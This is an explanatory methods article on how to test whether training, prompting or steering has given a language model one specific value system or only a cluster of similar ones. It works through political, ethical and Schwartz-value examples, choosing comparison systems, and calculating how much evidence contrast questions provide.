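# Testing whether an AI model has learned one value system or a cluster of similar ones

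## Why a gain over a baseline does not show which values were learned

Developers and researchers often try to give an AI language model a particular set of values. A company may want its assistant to follow a written code of conduct, or a political scientist may want a model to answer survey questions as one party's supporters would. To find out whether the attempt worked, they usually test the model for the intended values before and after the change and compare the scores. A higher score shows that the change had some effect, but not which values the model learned, because many sets of values are very similar and a model that has moved toward a whole group of them will score higher on a test for any one of them.

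Suppose a developer trains a model on texts written from the standpoint of social democracy, which keeps markets and private ownership but corrects their results through taxes, public services and strong unions. On a 100-point test of social democracy, the trained model scores 30 points higher than the untrained one. The developer then uses a test of democratic socialism, whose supporters want much the same taxes and services but also want to move major industries into public or worker ownership. On that test, the trained model scores 26 points higher than the untrained one. The gain for social democracy is therefore only 4 points larger than the gain for a closely related value system.

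### The terms

A value system is a set of priorities and reasons that guides judgments across many questions, such as a political ideology, an ethical theory, a religious tradition or a written character. In the example, social democracy is the target, the value system that the developer meant to instil. Democratic socialism is a neighbour, a different value system that gives the same answers as the target on most questions. Neighbours that tend to appear together form a cluster, here the economic left. The baseline is the untrained model, though some experimenters instead use a model with a random or neutral change. Specificity is how much more an intervention moves the model toward its target than toward a neighbour, which here is 30 minus 26, or 4 points.

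Experimenters can change a model's values in several ways. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, describes two phases of training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it with a much smaller set of examples or with human feedback on its answers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message, such as a request to answer as a social democrat, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. A steering vector changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it writes. The experimenter typically records these activations under two contrasting instructions, takes the average difference, and adds that difference to the activations while the model answers new questions.

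A simple program can score multiple-choice answers, but free text requires a judge, often a second language model that follows a written scoring guide. Ye and colleagues treat traits and values in language models as systematic patterns of response and make no claim about inner experience. That is enough to define "learning" a value system here, because the question is which pattern a model has acquired.

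### Four explanations of the 30 points

At least four things could have produced the 30-point gain, alone or in combination. Testing for each one requires a different comparison.

| Explanation of the gain | Comparison that tests it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned social democracy | A model given democratic socialism by the same method, on questions where the two ideologies call for different answers | Both models answer those questions alike |
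| The model learned the whole cluster | The same two models on the same questions | The social-democratic model moves clearly further toward the social-democratic answers |
| The model became more opinionated, or readier to reason in moral and political terms | A model trained on equally firm opinions that share no political direction | That model gains nearly nothing on the social-democracy test |
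| Training of any kind would have moved the score | A model trained for as long on neutral text in the same format | That model gains nearly nothing on the social-democracy test |

The cluster explanation deserves to be taken seriously. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers, all in dry academic prose and confined to economics. The right-leaning version moved the model rightward on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, and the left-leaning version moved it leftward. Answers to questions without political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, which suggests that the training shifted the model's political views specifically rather than just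 disturbing its answers in general. The effect was smaller on OpinionsQA, an outside benchmark of opinion-survey questions, where the model's partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

The experiment shows that learning one part of a cluster can lead a model to adopt the rest. It cannot show where within the left or the right a model ended up, because Graham and colleagues measured position on a single left–right scale. The problem also arises outside politics. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines on a large scale how training a model on one value changes its adherence to values outside the training. A developer cannot always tell which values a model learned by inspecting the training data, because the same examples may fit several value systems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li,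 Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrated this with statements about cheese.

The third explanation is that the model has become more opinionated in general. Many chat models decline to take sides on political questions. If a judge gives little credit for neutral answers, any training that gets the model to state opinions may raise its score, particularly if the opinions it already leaned toward suit the test. Terry (2026) found something similar in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a model to favour sports teams from coastal US states and another to favour teams from the American South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions, the two copies mostly gave similar answers, and both differed markedly from the original model. Both supported gun rights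 more than the original did, but they also supported abortion, so there was no consistent partisan tilt.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since every training example paired a question about a favourite team with an unambiguous answer. The study is small, and Terry adds that some of the change may be noise, because the fine-tuned models often failed to defend their answers coherently. Either way, it is hard to attribute the Southern copy's support for gun rights to Southern politics, because the coastal copy shifted in the same direction. Comparing only the Southern copy with the original would not have revealed this.

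Steering vectors have a similar problem. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, point out that an instruction to apply a named ethical theory both asks for a theory and specifies which one, while a neutral instruction does neither. A vector built from the contrast between these instructions mixes the two requests. In their experiments, the general request to apply some theory dominated, so vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics had much the same effect. A random vector doesn't contain that general request, so the request may account for a steering vector's whole advantage over a random one. To isolate the effect of the particular theory, the control must also contain the general request.

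Results from a political test make the last explanation, that any training would have moved the score, plausible. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one of political text and one of neutral text for each of four tasks, such as summarisation and question answering. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a 62-question quiz that places the respondent on a social and an economic axis. Neutral text produced a significant shift on the social axis in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, compared with 13 for political text. On the economic axis, each kind of text produced a significant shift in 11 of the 16. These counts record only whether a shift was statistically significant, so political text may still have caused larger shifts or shifts in a more consistent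 direction. Even so, a significant change from the model before fine-tuning is weak evidence that the content of the training mattered. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) use the word "drift" for this kind of change, which appears whatever trait the experimenter was trying to instil.

Training on neutral data can raise a model's score for extreme views, as another result from Graham and colleagues shows. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-trained model and the model trained on balanced economics both scored 0.28, so the increase does not show an effect specific to right-leaning data. The right-trained model also scored 0.31 on the equivalent test of hard-left views, up from 0.11, which means it had become more likely to produce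 extreme content in both directions.

Many of those prompts, however, push for an extreme answer, for instance by stating a bigoted claim as though everyone accepted it. Graham and colleagues therefore isolated eight open questions that only ask what the model thinks about a group or topic. On these, the right-trained model gave extreme answers 28% of the time (with a wide 95% interval, from 7% to 48%), while the balanced and original models gave none. The same pair of models thus looked identical on one set of questions and quite different on another, because a control can reveal a difference only if the questions allow it to appear.

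The controls in the table therefore test different explanations. If a model trained on neutral text gains nothing on the social-democracy test, the developer can dismiss the fourth explanation but not the cluster explanation. A matched neighbour model, which is taught the neighbouring value system by the same method and with the same amount and kind of data, controls for more. To the extent that both models have become more opinionated, drifted, or moved toward the left in general, these shared changes largely cancel out when the developer compares them. The developer still needs the other controls to find out which of the shared causes produced most of the 30-point gain.

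### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addresses the same problem in psychological testing. It distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring the same quality agree. Discriminant validity means that the test does not correlate too strongly with tests meant to measure different qualities. The paper's classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The scores therefore gave little reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability.

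A measure can have discriminant validity and still respond to things other than its target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a good tool will also pick up some anxiety, but it must predict depression better than anxiety. Similarly, a rise in the score on the democratic-socialism test is not in itself a defect, because a model that had learned social democracy perfectly would still agree with democratic socialists about most things.

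The 4-point gap is therefore ambiguous too. It may be small because the model learned the cluster, or because the tests are poor at telling the two ideologies apart. Suppose both tests contain the same 100 questions, and the ideologies call for different answers on only ten of them. The entire gap then comes from those ten questions, and 4 points would be evidence that the model had learned a fair part of the distinction. If the ideologies differed on sixty questions, the same gap would be evidence that it had learned almost none. To interpret the gap, the developer needs to know how many of the questions are contrast items, meaning questions on which the target and the neighbour call for different answers or reasons.

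### When the difference matters

Whether this testing is worthwhile depends on how the result will be used. It clearly matters when a developer claims that a model follows a particular published document. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models each describe how the developer wants its models to behave. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that developers should report how closely their models adhere to such documents, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for measuring adherence. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6, which is a comparison with a baseline.

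A model that is simply honest, helpful and cautious would satisfy much of either company's document. According to the notes in *Constitutional Adherence*, Anthropic's test partly allows for this by concentrating on 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to depart from what a generically well-behaved model would do. However, departing from generic good behaviour does not necessarily distinguish the constitution from a rival one, so a high score could still be compatible with several detailed documents similar in spirit.

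Simulated voters are a second case. A campaign that uses a model in place of a social-democratic party's supporters will probably want to know how those supporters would react to the issues that divide the left, such as public ownership of industry. A model that has learned only the cluster will be least reliable on those issues, even if it predicts views on health care or taxes well. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) sets a higher standard of proof for simulating people than for describing a model's own behaviour. The model must reproduce the responses of the specified population, and the match must hold when the wording and design of the task change.

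A religious user who wants guidance from their own tradition has a more personal stake. A Catholic who asks about remarriage after a civil divorce needs to hear about annulment. A model with a broadly Christian outlook might instead give the answer of a Protestant church that permits remarriage, and the user may be unable to tell.

In other situations, it is enough to show that a model has shifted toward the cluster. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, and it moved left on unrelated topics about 90% as far as the model trained on left-leaning economics. An employer checking for unwanted political slant has reason to act on that result whether the model now resembles a social democrat or a democratic socialist. Likewise, a developer who only wants a model to refuse a certain kind of harmful request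 gains little from telling neighbouring value systems apart if any of them would lead the model to refuse.

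## Choosing the neighbouring value systems to test against

The choice of comparison systems largely determines how hard a test of specificity is to pass. A model trained toward social democracy would almost certainly stand out from one trained toward fascism, even if it had learned only a general leaning to the left. It might not stand out from one trained toward democratic socialism. A developer who chooses the comparison after seeing the results could make a very unspecific intervention look specific.

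A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List candidate neighbours from a theory of how values relate, from data on which groups of people agree, and from the training data itself.
2. Ask the untrained model to answer a broad set of questions as a follower of the target and then of each candidate, and count how often the answers match.
3. Drop any candidate if nobody can write questions that separate it from the target.
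4. From the rest, choose a nearest neighbour, one or two other members of the cluster, a distant system and an opposite one.
5. Fix this list before testing the trained model.

Similarity of wording is a poor substitute for the first two steps, because two manifestos can share a vocabulary and disagree about most policies.

### Neighbours in theory

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values is a common starting point. It arranges ten broad values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Adjacent values serve compatible goals, and opposite values conflict. Benevolence (care for the people one is close to) is therefore next to universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and both are opposite power and achievement.

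Schwartz based the original theory on a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered, according to *Whose Values?* (2025). A later version divides the same circle into 19 values. Its proponents compare the circle to the continuum of colours, so the boundaries between adjacent values are partly a matter of convention.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places 20 values around the circle at 18-degree intervals and uses the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity. Values *k* steps apart therefore have an expected similarity of cos(*k* × 18°), which is 0.95 for adjacent values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values.

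If the target is a single priority, such as security, a developer can read its neighbours off the circle. For a political ideology or a religion, the developer first has to describe it as a profile across all ten values, and that profile can miss differences between systems. For example, social democracy and democratic socialism both rank universalism highly and disagree mainly about who should own industry, which the circle doesn't cover. In general, the circle helps find systems with slightly different priorities, but not systems that share priorities and differ in their institutions, factual beliefs or methods of reasoning.

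Even for single values, the circle needs some interpretation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, used it to select pairs of conflicting values. They left out hedonism against security because hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition, although security belongs to the same broad group as those two, conservation. The three conservation values also shifted differently when the researchers forced ten models to make urgent choices with no compromise. Security rose in relative priority in all ten models and conformity in eight, but tradition fell in nine. A developer who used tradition to represent the whole group would have missed the rise in the other two values.

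### Neighbours by measured agreement

A developer can instead look for groups of people who give similar answers. The simplest method is to average each group's answers to every question in a large survey, then treat the groups with the smallest average difference across questions as neighbours. Developers can compare political parties in a similar way, using legislators' voting records. Both methods can reveal neighbours that no theory of values would suggest, including ideologies with similar priorities but different institutions.

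Surveys and votes also have limits. Groups may agree for unrelated reasons, as when environmentalists and conservative farmers oppose the same motorway. Party discipline can hide disagreement, and neither surveys nor votes cover questions that nobody asked. A newly written constitution for an AI model has no followers to survey.

Comparisons between countries are also difficult because the same question may not measure the same thing everywhere. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that value scores from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, cannot be meaningfully compared outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A small distance between two countries on that survey may therefore reflect how people understood the questions as well as what they value. There is better evidence that scores are comparable for a short version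 of Schwartz's questionnaire in the European Social Survey.

National averages can also conceal differences in values within a country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents and 106 language models in the same space of ten Schwartz values. The people fell into five broad types, and each country had a different mix of them, so a country is a poor stand-in for any single value system.

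The same study shows that describing a model by its closest country can be misleading, because the two may not be very similar. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart on a measure that compares both the average and the spread of answers, and most of the models were farther than that from even their closest country. A developer can still ask whether training moved such a model more toward one country than toward another.

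### Neighbours on the training data

Value systems that would have produced the same training examples as the target are the easiest candidates to overlook, and they may otherwise have little in common with it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with statements about cheese, in an experiment on what they call model spec midtraining. In this extra stage of training, just before fine-tuning, the model reads synthetic documents about how its developer wants it to behave and why.

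In the experiment's hypothetical scenario, a developer wants a model to prefer affordable, accessible things to expensive, scarce ones. The only training data are conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a concern for affordability and a fondness for American culture equally well. They also fit a model that likes certain cheeses and has no wider values.

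Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-America values. They started with two copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy on documents about the first specification and the other on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

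The tests covered subjects that were absent from the fine-tuning. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the pro-America model endorsed more pro-America positions on economics and culture. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds and plotted the results with error bars of one standard error. Models trained on the documents and then given general instruction training without the cheese conversations adopted the intended values less strongly.

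A test of specificity needs each model's score on the other model's value. The text of Li and colleagues' summary describes the affordability model's choices between cheap and expensive items and the pro-America model's political opinions, but not the affordability model's political opinions or the pro-America model's choices between items. Without those scores, the results show that each model moved toward its intended value, but not that it moved there more than the other model did. Suppose the affordability model's preference for cheap items rose by 20 points and the pro-America model's rose by 18, perhaps because the American products in its documents were mostly mass-market goods. Both models would have passed their own tests, but the choice of documents would have made only a 2-point difference to the preference for cheap items.

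Checking this requires four scores, one for each model on each value. The developer should compare the two models on the same questions, because choices between cheap and expensive furniture may be easier or harder to shift than opinions about economic policy. If the affordability model scores higher than the other model on affordability, and the pro-America model scores higher on pro-America values, the different documents led to different values. This is a strong design because both models had identical fine-tuning, so the cheese conversations alone cannot explain a difference between them.

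Affordability and patriotism are indistinguishable on the cheese data, so patriotism is the critical comparison for a model trained on that data to value affordability. Neither Schwartz's circle nor a survey would probably suggest this comparison, because the two values are not neighbours in general. For example, they conflict over a tariff that protects domestic factories but raises prices.

To find such candidates, a developer can calculate how well each value system fits the training data:

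fit = training examples in which the system favours the trained answer ÷ all training examples

The list should include any value system that fits the training data nearly as well as the target does, even if the two differ widely in situations the data doesn't cover. It helps to show a sample of the data to people who don't know the target and ask them which values could explain it. The list should also include narrow explanations, such as a taste for mild cheese.

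No list of neighbouring value systems can be complete, because indefinitely many value systems fit any finite set of examples. A good fit with the examples also doesn't show which value system the model will adopt. That depends partly on what the model learned earlier, as the two sets of documents demonstrate, although further training may weaken the documents' influence.

### Whether a human map holds for a model

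Theory and surveys describe how people organise values. If a model organises them differently, the system that is closest to the target for people may not be the one the model is most likely to learn instead. Lin warns that the structure found in people's answers to a questionnaire may not reappear in a model's answers. Training a model to be agreeable can also raise its scores on all socially desirable items together, so that separate traits merge into one general factor.

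Models reproduce Schwartz's circle well under certain instructions. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and compared the correlations between values with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. With plain instructions, repeated runs did not resemble a human population. When the researchers told the model in each run to answer as a person with one stated priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws", the correlations followed the circle closely. *GYROval* (2026) therefore treats this as a finding about models under a particular prompt.

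*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) obtained similar results with seven models and ten prompts, each describing a person who holds one dominant value. The resulting maps scored roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for similarity to human maps, where 1 is a perfect match. The value descriptions in the prompts and the questionnaire both came from Schwartz's theory, so the models may have been drawing on what they had read about it. The results are still good evidence that models know which values tend to go together in people, but weaker evidence about which values will change together when a developer trains a model.

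Evidence from inside models is more mixed. Abootorabi and colleagues built steering vectors for 20 values and compared the similarities between the vectors with those the circle predicts. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51 in the base version but only 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. Three other methods, which adjust a vector directly until the model gives the desired answers, produced no significant correlation in either version, although they steered the model toward the target value about as well. Which values are neighbours may therefore depend on how the developer instils them.

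*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from models that expressed a value spontaneously with vectors from models instructed to express it. The component common to both matched Schwartz's four broad groups of values fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and his ten separate values better than chance. The component that differed between them did not reproduce Schwartz's circle of values.

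Models show a similar pattern when they misidentify values. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Across 20 models, 50.9% of the wrong answers named a value adjacent to the correct one, compared with 24.4% expected from each model's general preference for certain labels. Opposite values made up 6.4% of the errors, compared with an expected 10.8%. But the confusions often ran mainly in one direction. Models labelled universalism as benevolence 29.5% of the time and benevolence as universalism only 2.9% of the time, a difference that symmetrical distances on a circle cannot represent.

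Other studies find a poorer match between models and people. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements, then compared the structure of the rankings, meaning how the statements related to one another. The highest rank correlation between a model's structure and the human one was 0.18. This may overstate the mismatch, because the human structure came from differences between people, whereas each model's came from differences between ten repeated runs of the same prompt. Two small Qwen models gave identical rankings every time, so they had no measurable structure.

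In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a result that is more serious for the choice of neighbours. They altered the values of two small models, using role descriptions and changes to internal features, and recorded which other values changed. They compared the results with a map of expected effects that GPT-4o had drawn up using Schwartz's theory. For Gemma-2B under role descriptions, values that the map marked as likely to change did so 51% of the time, while those it marked as unaffected changed 60% of the time. In the other three comparisons, too, the values marked as likely to change did so less often than those marked as unaffected. A map derived from the models' own answers did better. Values it marked as likely to change did so 57% to 74% of the time, against 46% to 56% for those it marked as unaffected. The first map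 may have failed partly because of how GPT-4o applied the theory, since most of the 17 values in the experiment were not Schwartz's own.

These studies support using the circle to identify broad regions, but not to decide which of several nearby values is nearest in a particular model. The second step of the procedure therefore measures agreement in the untrained model. If the model's answers as a social democrat match its answers as a green on 85% of questions and its answers as a democratic socialist on 92%, democratic socialism is the better candidate for nearest neighbour. This measurement shows how the model portrays the systems on request, but training may connect them differently. A developer who has already trained many models can also use factor analysis to find clusters of values that change together.

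Models may also vary less than people do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the answers of 47 people spread over a broad region of the value space, while those of ten models fell into two compact clusters. This may make close neighbours difficult to separate. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when an instruction strongly promotes universalism and strongly suppresses benevolence, the promotion usually has the stronger effect and benevolence moves back toward neutral.

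### A ladder of comparison systems

A single comparison, even with a well-chosen neighbour, leaves several explanations of a gain open. Comparisons at several distances help to separate them.

| Comparison system | Example for a social-democratic target | If the model moves toward it as much as toward the target | If the model moves clearly less toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Democratic socialism | The test gives no evidence that the model learned more than the two systems share | The model learned something that distinguishes the target from this neighbour |
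| One or two others from the cluster | Social liberalism, green politics | The model may have learned only a general leaning to the left | The model learned a narrower part of the left, possibly one that includes the nearest neighbour |
| Distant system | Stoic ethics | The model probably became more opinionated or readier to moralise, or drifted | The change was not a general one, but the model may still have learned only the cluster |
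| Opposite system | Free-market libertarianism | The model became more extreme in general, or the test rewards any firm opinion | The change had a political direction, which any left-wing system could have produced |

The members of the cluster should differ from the target in different directions. When the target is social democracy, the cluster could include democratic socialism, which is further left on ownership, and social liberalism, which is further right. A model that has moved too far left will appear to have learned social democracy specifically when compared with social liberalism, but not when compared with democratic socialism. If both comparison systems were to the left of the target, a model that had become only mildly left-wing might also appear to have learned social democracy.

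Distant and opposite systems test different things. A distant system's answers have little to do with the target's, as with values a quarter of the circle apart. The Stoic emphasis on self-control has almost no bearing on tax rates, so a large gain on a test of Stoicism after social-democratic training would suggest a general change in how the model answers. Scores on an opposite system should fall. If they rise, the result resembles Graham and colleagues' finding that right-leaning training also made a model more likely to produce extreme left-wing content.

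The developer can also use the opposite system to check the test. Before training, the developer can instruct the model to answer as a libertarian and then as a social democrat. If the test scores barely differ, either the questions aren't sensitive enough or the model isn't following the instructions, and the developer has to find out which before drawing conclusions about closer neighbours.

The ladder should include any rival value system that fits the training data, however distant it is from the intended one. In the cheese experiment, most people would call patriotism a distant system, but it is the most important comparison because the training examples fit it too. A large gain in patriotism would suggest that the model had learned the wrong lesson from the data, and had not just become more opinionated.

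### How near is too near

Some value systems are too similar for any behavioural test to separate. If two systems call for the same answers, with the same stated reasons, to every possible question, a model that has learned one behaves exactly like a model that has learned the other. The developer can then claim only that the model learned one of the two, without saying which.

This limit applies to all possible questions, not just those already in the test. The affordability and pro-America explanations predicted the same choices about cheese but different choices on other subjects. Before giving up on telling a close pair apart, the developer should look for unfamiliar subjects on which the two systems might disagree, especially situations where two of their shared priorities conflict.

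More often, two systems differ on only a few questions, which makes the difference hard to measure. If they call for different answers on 2% of a broad set of questions, even a model that had learned the target perfectly would score only 2 points higher out of 100 when graded against the target than when graded against the neighbour on the same questions. The standard error of a single score on 100 yes-or-no questions can be as large as 5 points, so an ordinary test would probably miss the difference. A test made up mostly of contrast items could detect it, if the developer can write enough of them.

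Neighbouring values are also closer together when a theory divides values more finely. Abootorabi and colleagues' formula gives adjacent values an expected similarity of 0.95 when the circle contains 20 values, and would give 0.81 with ten equally spaced values. A developer who cannot distinguish two of the 20 may still be able to distinguish the broader values they belong to, and should then make the claim about those broader values.

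People who know both systems can help the developer decide how similar a neighbouring system can be and still be useful for testing. The developer can give them unlabelled draft answers and ask which system each one comes from. Perfect agreement is unlikely, since two people in Chetvergov and colleagues' study independently chose the same one of ten values for only 62.4% of the texts. But if informed people cannot match the answers to the systems better than chance, the developer has no sound basis for scoring a model on the difference. The developer should then describe the target and that neighbour as a single system, and the next-nearest system becomes the closest useful comparison.

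## Writing questions on which neighbours disagree

Most questions in an ordinary values questionnaire do little to separate neighbours. In a study of value conflicts, Zhang and colleagues gave models a 40-item questionnaire by Schwartz. One item describes a person who thinks it "important that every person in the world be treated equally". A social democrat and a democratic socialist would both identify with that person. Such items can measure how strongly someone holds a broad value, but researchers need contrast items, on which neighbours disagree, to tell neighbours apart. They can estimate in advance how many they need.

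### How much evidence one question provides

Suppose a follower of the target answers yes to a question with probability *p*, and a follower of the neighbour with probability *q*. A yes from the model is then *p*/*q* times as likely if it has learned the target as if it has learned the neighbour. For a no, the ratio is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). When the answers to different questions are independent, these likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the model has in fact learned the target, the average contribution of one question is

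information per item = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. A developer who starts with even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the target needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. For an item with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, the calculation is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.0823 nats.

| Target says yes | Neighbour says yes | Information per item | Items needed, on average, for 20-to-1 odds |
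|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 0.006 nats | about 520 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 nats | about 37 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.758 nats | about 2 |

The top row is a typical item that both systems endorse. A questionnaire would need hundreds of such items to tell the systems apart as well as two items on which they disagree.

These are averages, so a careful developer would use more items. With two 90-to-10 items, a model that has learned the target answers yes to both 81% of the time, which gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the target. But 18% of the time it answers yes to one and no to the other, and the two answers cancel out. Four such items reach 20 to 1 about 95% of the time. With 70-to-50 items, a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 takes about 95 items.

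The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to ten questions about nationalising the railways may all reflect a single opinion, in which case they provide little more evidence than one answer. The questions should therefore cover different issues.

The developer can also estimate *p* and *q* from the role-playing that helped to choose the neighbours, if the untrained model answers each draft item many times and people who know both systems check the results. Some of the largest gaps will be large by luck, so after choosing items the developer should measure their gaps again on fresh answers. The developer should also avoid entering 0% or 100% for any item, because one unexpected answer would then count as infinite evidence. Scoring each draft item for every value in the study can help to remove items whose answers depend on several values at once.

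### Three kinds of contrast item

The examples below separate social democracy from democratic socialism. The answers are simplified, since real followers of either ideology disagree among themselves.

| Kind of item | Example | Social-democratic answer | Democratic-socialist answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | A private water company keeps polluting rivers. (a) Heavier fines have solved the problem elsewhere. (b) Heavier fines have failed everywhere. Should the state take over the company? | (a) No; (b) yes | Yes in both cases |
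| Forced trade-off | A steelworks is closing. The government can afford either generous benefits and retraining for the workers, or a loan that lets them buy and run the plant. Which should it choose? | Benefits and retraining | The loan |
| Same verdict, different reasons | Should employees elect half of a large company's board? Give the main reason. | Yes, to balance the power of owners and workers | Yes, as a step toward workers owning the company |

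The idea of a contrast set comes from tests of language understanding. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) explains that test writers leave patterns in their questions, and a model can score well by exploiting those patterns without having the intended ability. To address this, the paper proposes contrast sets, which experts create by making small edits to existing questions that change the correct answer. In one example, a model has to decide whether a sentence about two dogs correctly describes a pair of photographs. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes a true sentence false. The team wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original questions, by up to 25%.

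Gardner and colleagues also propose a strict score, contrast consistency, which gives credit only if a model answers every version correctly. On the water-company item, a model that always favours public ownership fails version (a), and one that always opposes it fails version (b). A model passes only if its answers depend on whether regulation works, which is what matters to the social democrat in this example. Because the two answers concern the same company, the developer should treat them as one item with four possible answer patterns. The information is then the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the four patterns.

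Passing these questions is weaker evidence than failing them. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model has not learned a distinction but cannot confirm that it has, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

How informative an item is also depends on which two value systems the developer compares. The steelworks question may separate the two socialist traditions well, but a social liberal would probably choose benefits and retraining too, so comparisons with other members of the cluster need their own items. Questions on which the target and its nearest neighbour agree are still useful, because they show whether the model belongs to the cluster at all.

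### What forced trade-offs measure

A forced trade-off shows which of two values a model puts first when it cannot satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues used this design in a September 2026 study of ten models. They wrote one public, one professional and one personal scenario for each of 12 pairs of conflicting Schwartz values. In one scenario, which sets power against universalism, an upstream country plans a project that would secure its dominance of the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o filled in the details of the 36 scenarios to produce 1,440 questions, and each model answered all of them.

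GPT-4o also served as the judge, rating how strongly each answer expressed a value on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then centred the scores by subtracting each model's own mean. This removes some of the effect of a model being more emphatic or opinionated overall, which might otherwise make it appear to hold every value more strongly. However, centred scores show only relative priorities. When one value's score rises, others have to fall, so a neighbour's score can fall even if the model cares about it as much as before.

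The models' priorities in the scenarios differed from those in their questionnaire answers. Benevolence gained relative priority in all ten models, while universalism, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, lost relative priority in eight. A developer who used only the questionnaire would have missed this shift between the two values.

The study was not designed to distinguish neighbouring values, though, so none of its scenarios requires a choice between benevolence and universalism. A suitable question might be whether to spend an inheritance on a sister's education or on vaccines for strangers abroad.

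Zhang and colleagues also told two models to treat a single value as their supreme principle. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value, including two where it already ranked first without the instruction. This shows that a strong instruction can change how models answer the conflict questions, but the chosen value's rank does not show how far its neighbours rose with it.

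### Scoring the reasons

When two systems reach the same verdict, a yes-or-no score provides no information, but the reasons may provide a lot. Suppose 80% of social-democratic answers to the question about company boards give the balance of power as the main reason, compared with 20% of democratic-socialist answers. If the judge always identifies the reason correctly, each such item yields 0.83 nats, and reaching 20-to-1 odds takes about four items on average. If the judge mislabels one reason in five, the percentages become 68% and 32%, the yield falls to 0.27 nats, and the developer needs about 11 items.

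The judge also needs a scoring guide that lists each system's typical reasons separately, rather than one that only rewards thorough reasoning. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer whose family has sold highly toxic products for three generations now faces a ban. The tested model answers freely, and two judge models match its answer to one or more of four prepared courses of action. Each action has a list of roughly 13 considerations, and the judges count how many of them the answer mentions.

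Scoring the considerations an answer mentions captures more than scoring its verdict alone, but an answer that mentions every consideration gets full credit whichever one it treats as decisive. For example, a social democrat and a democratic socialist could both mention the balance of power and worker ownership. Asking for the main reason, and scoring only that, makes it harder for a model to match both value systems with one long answer.

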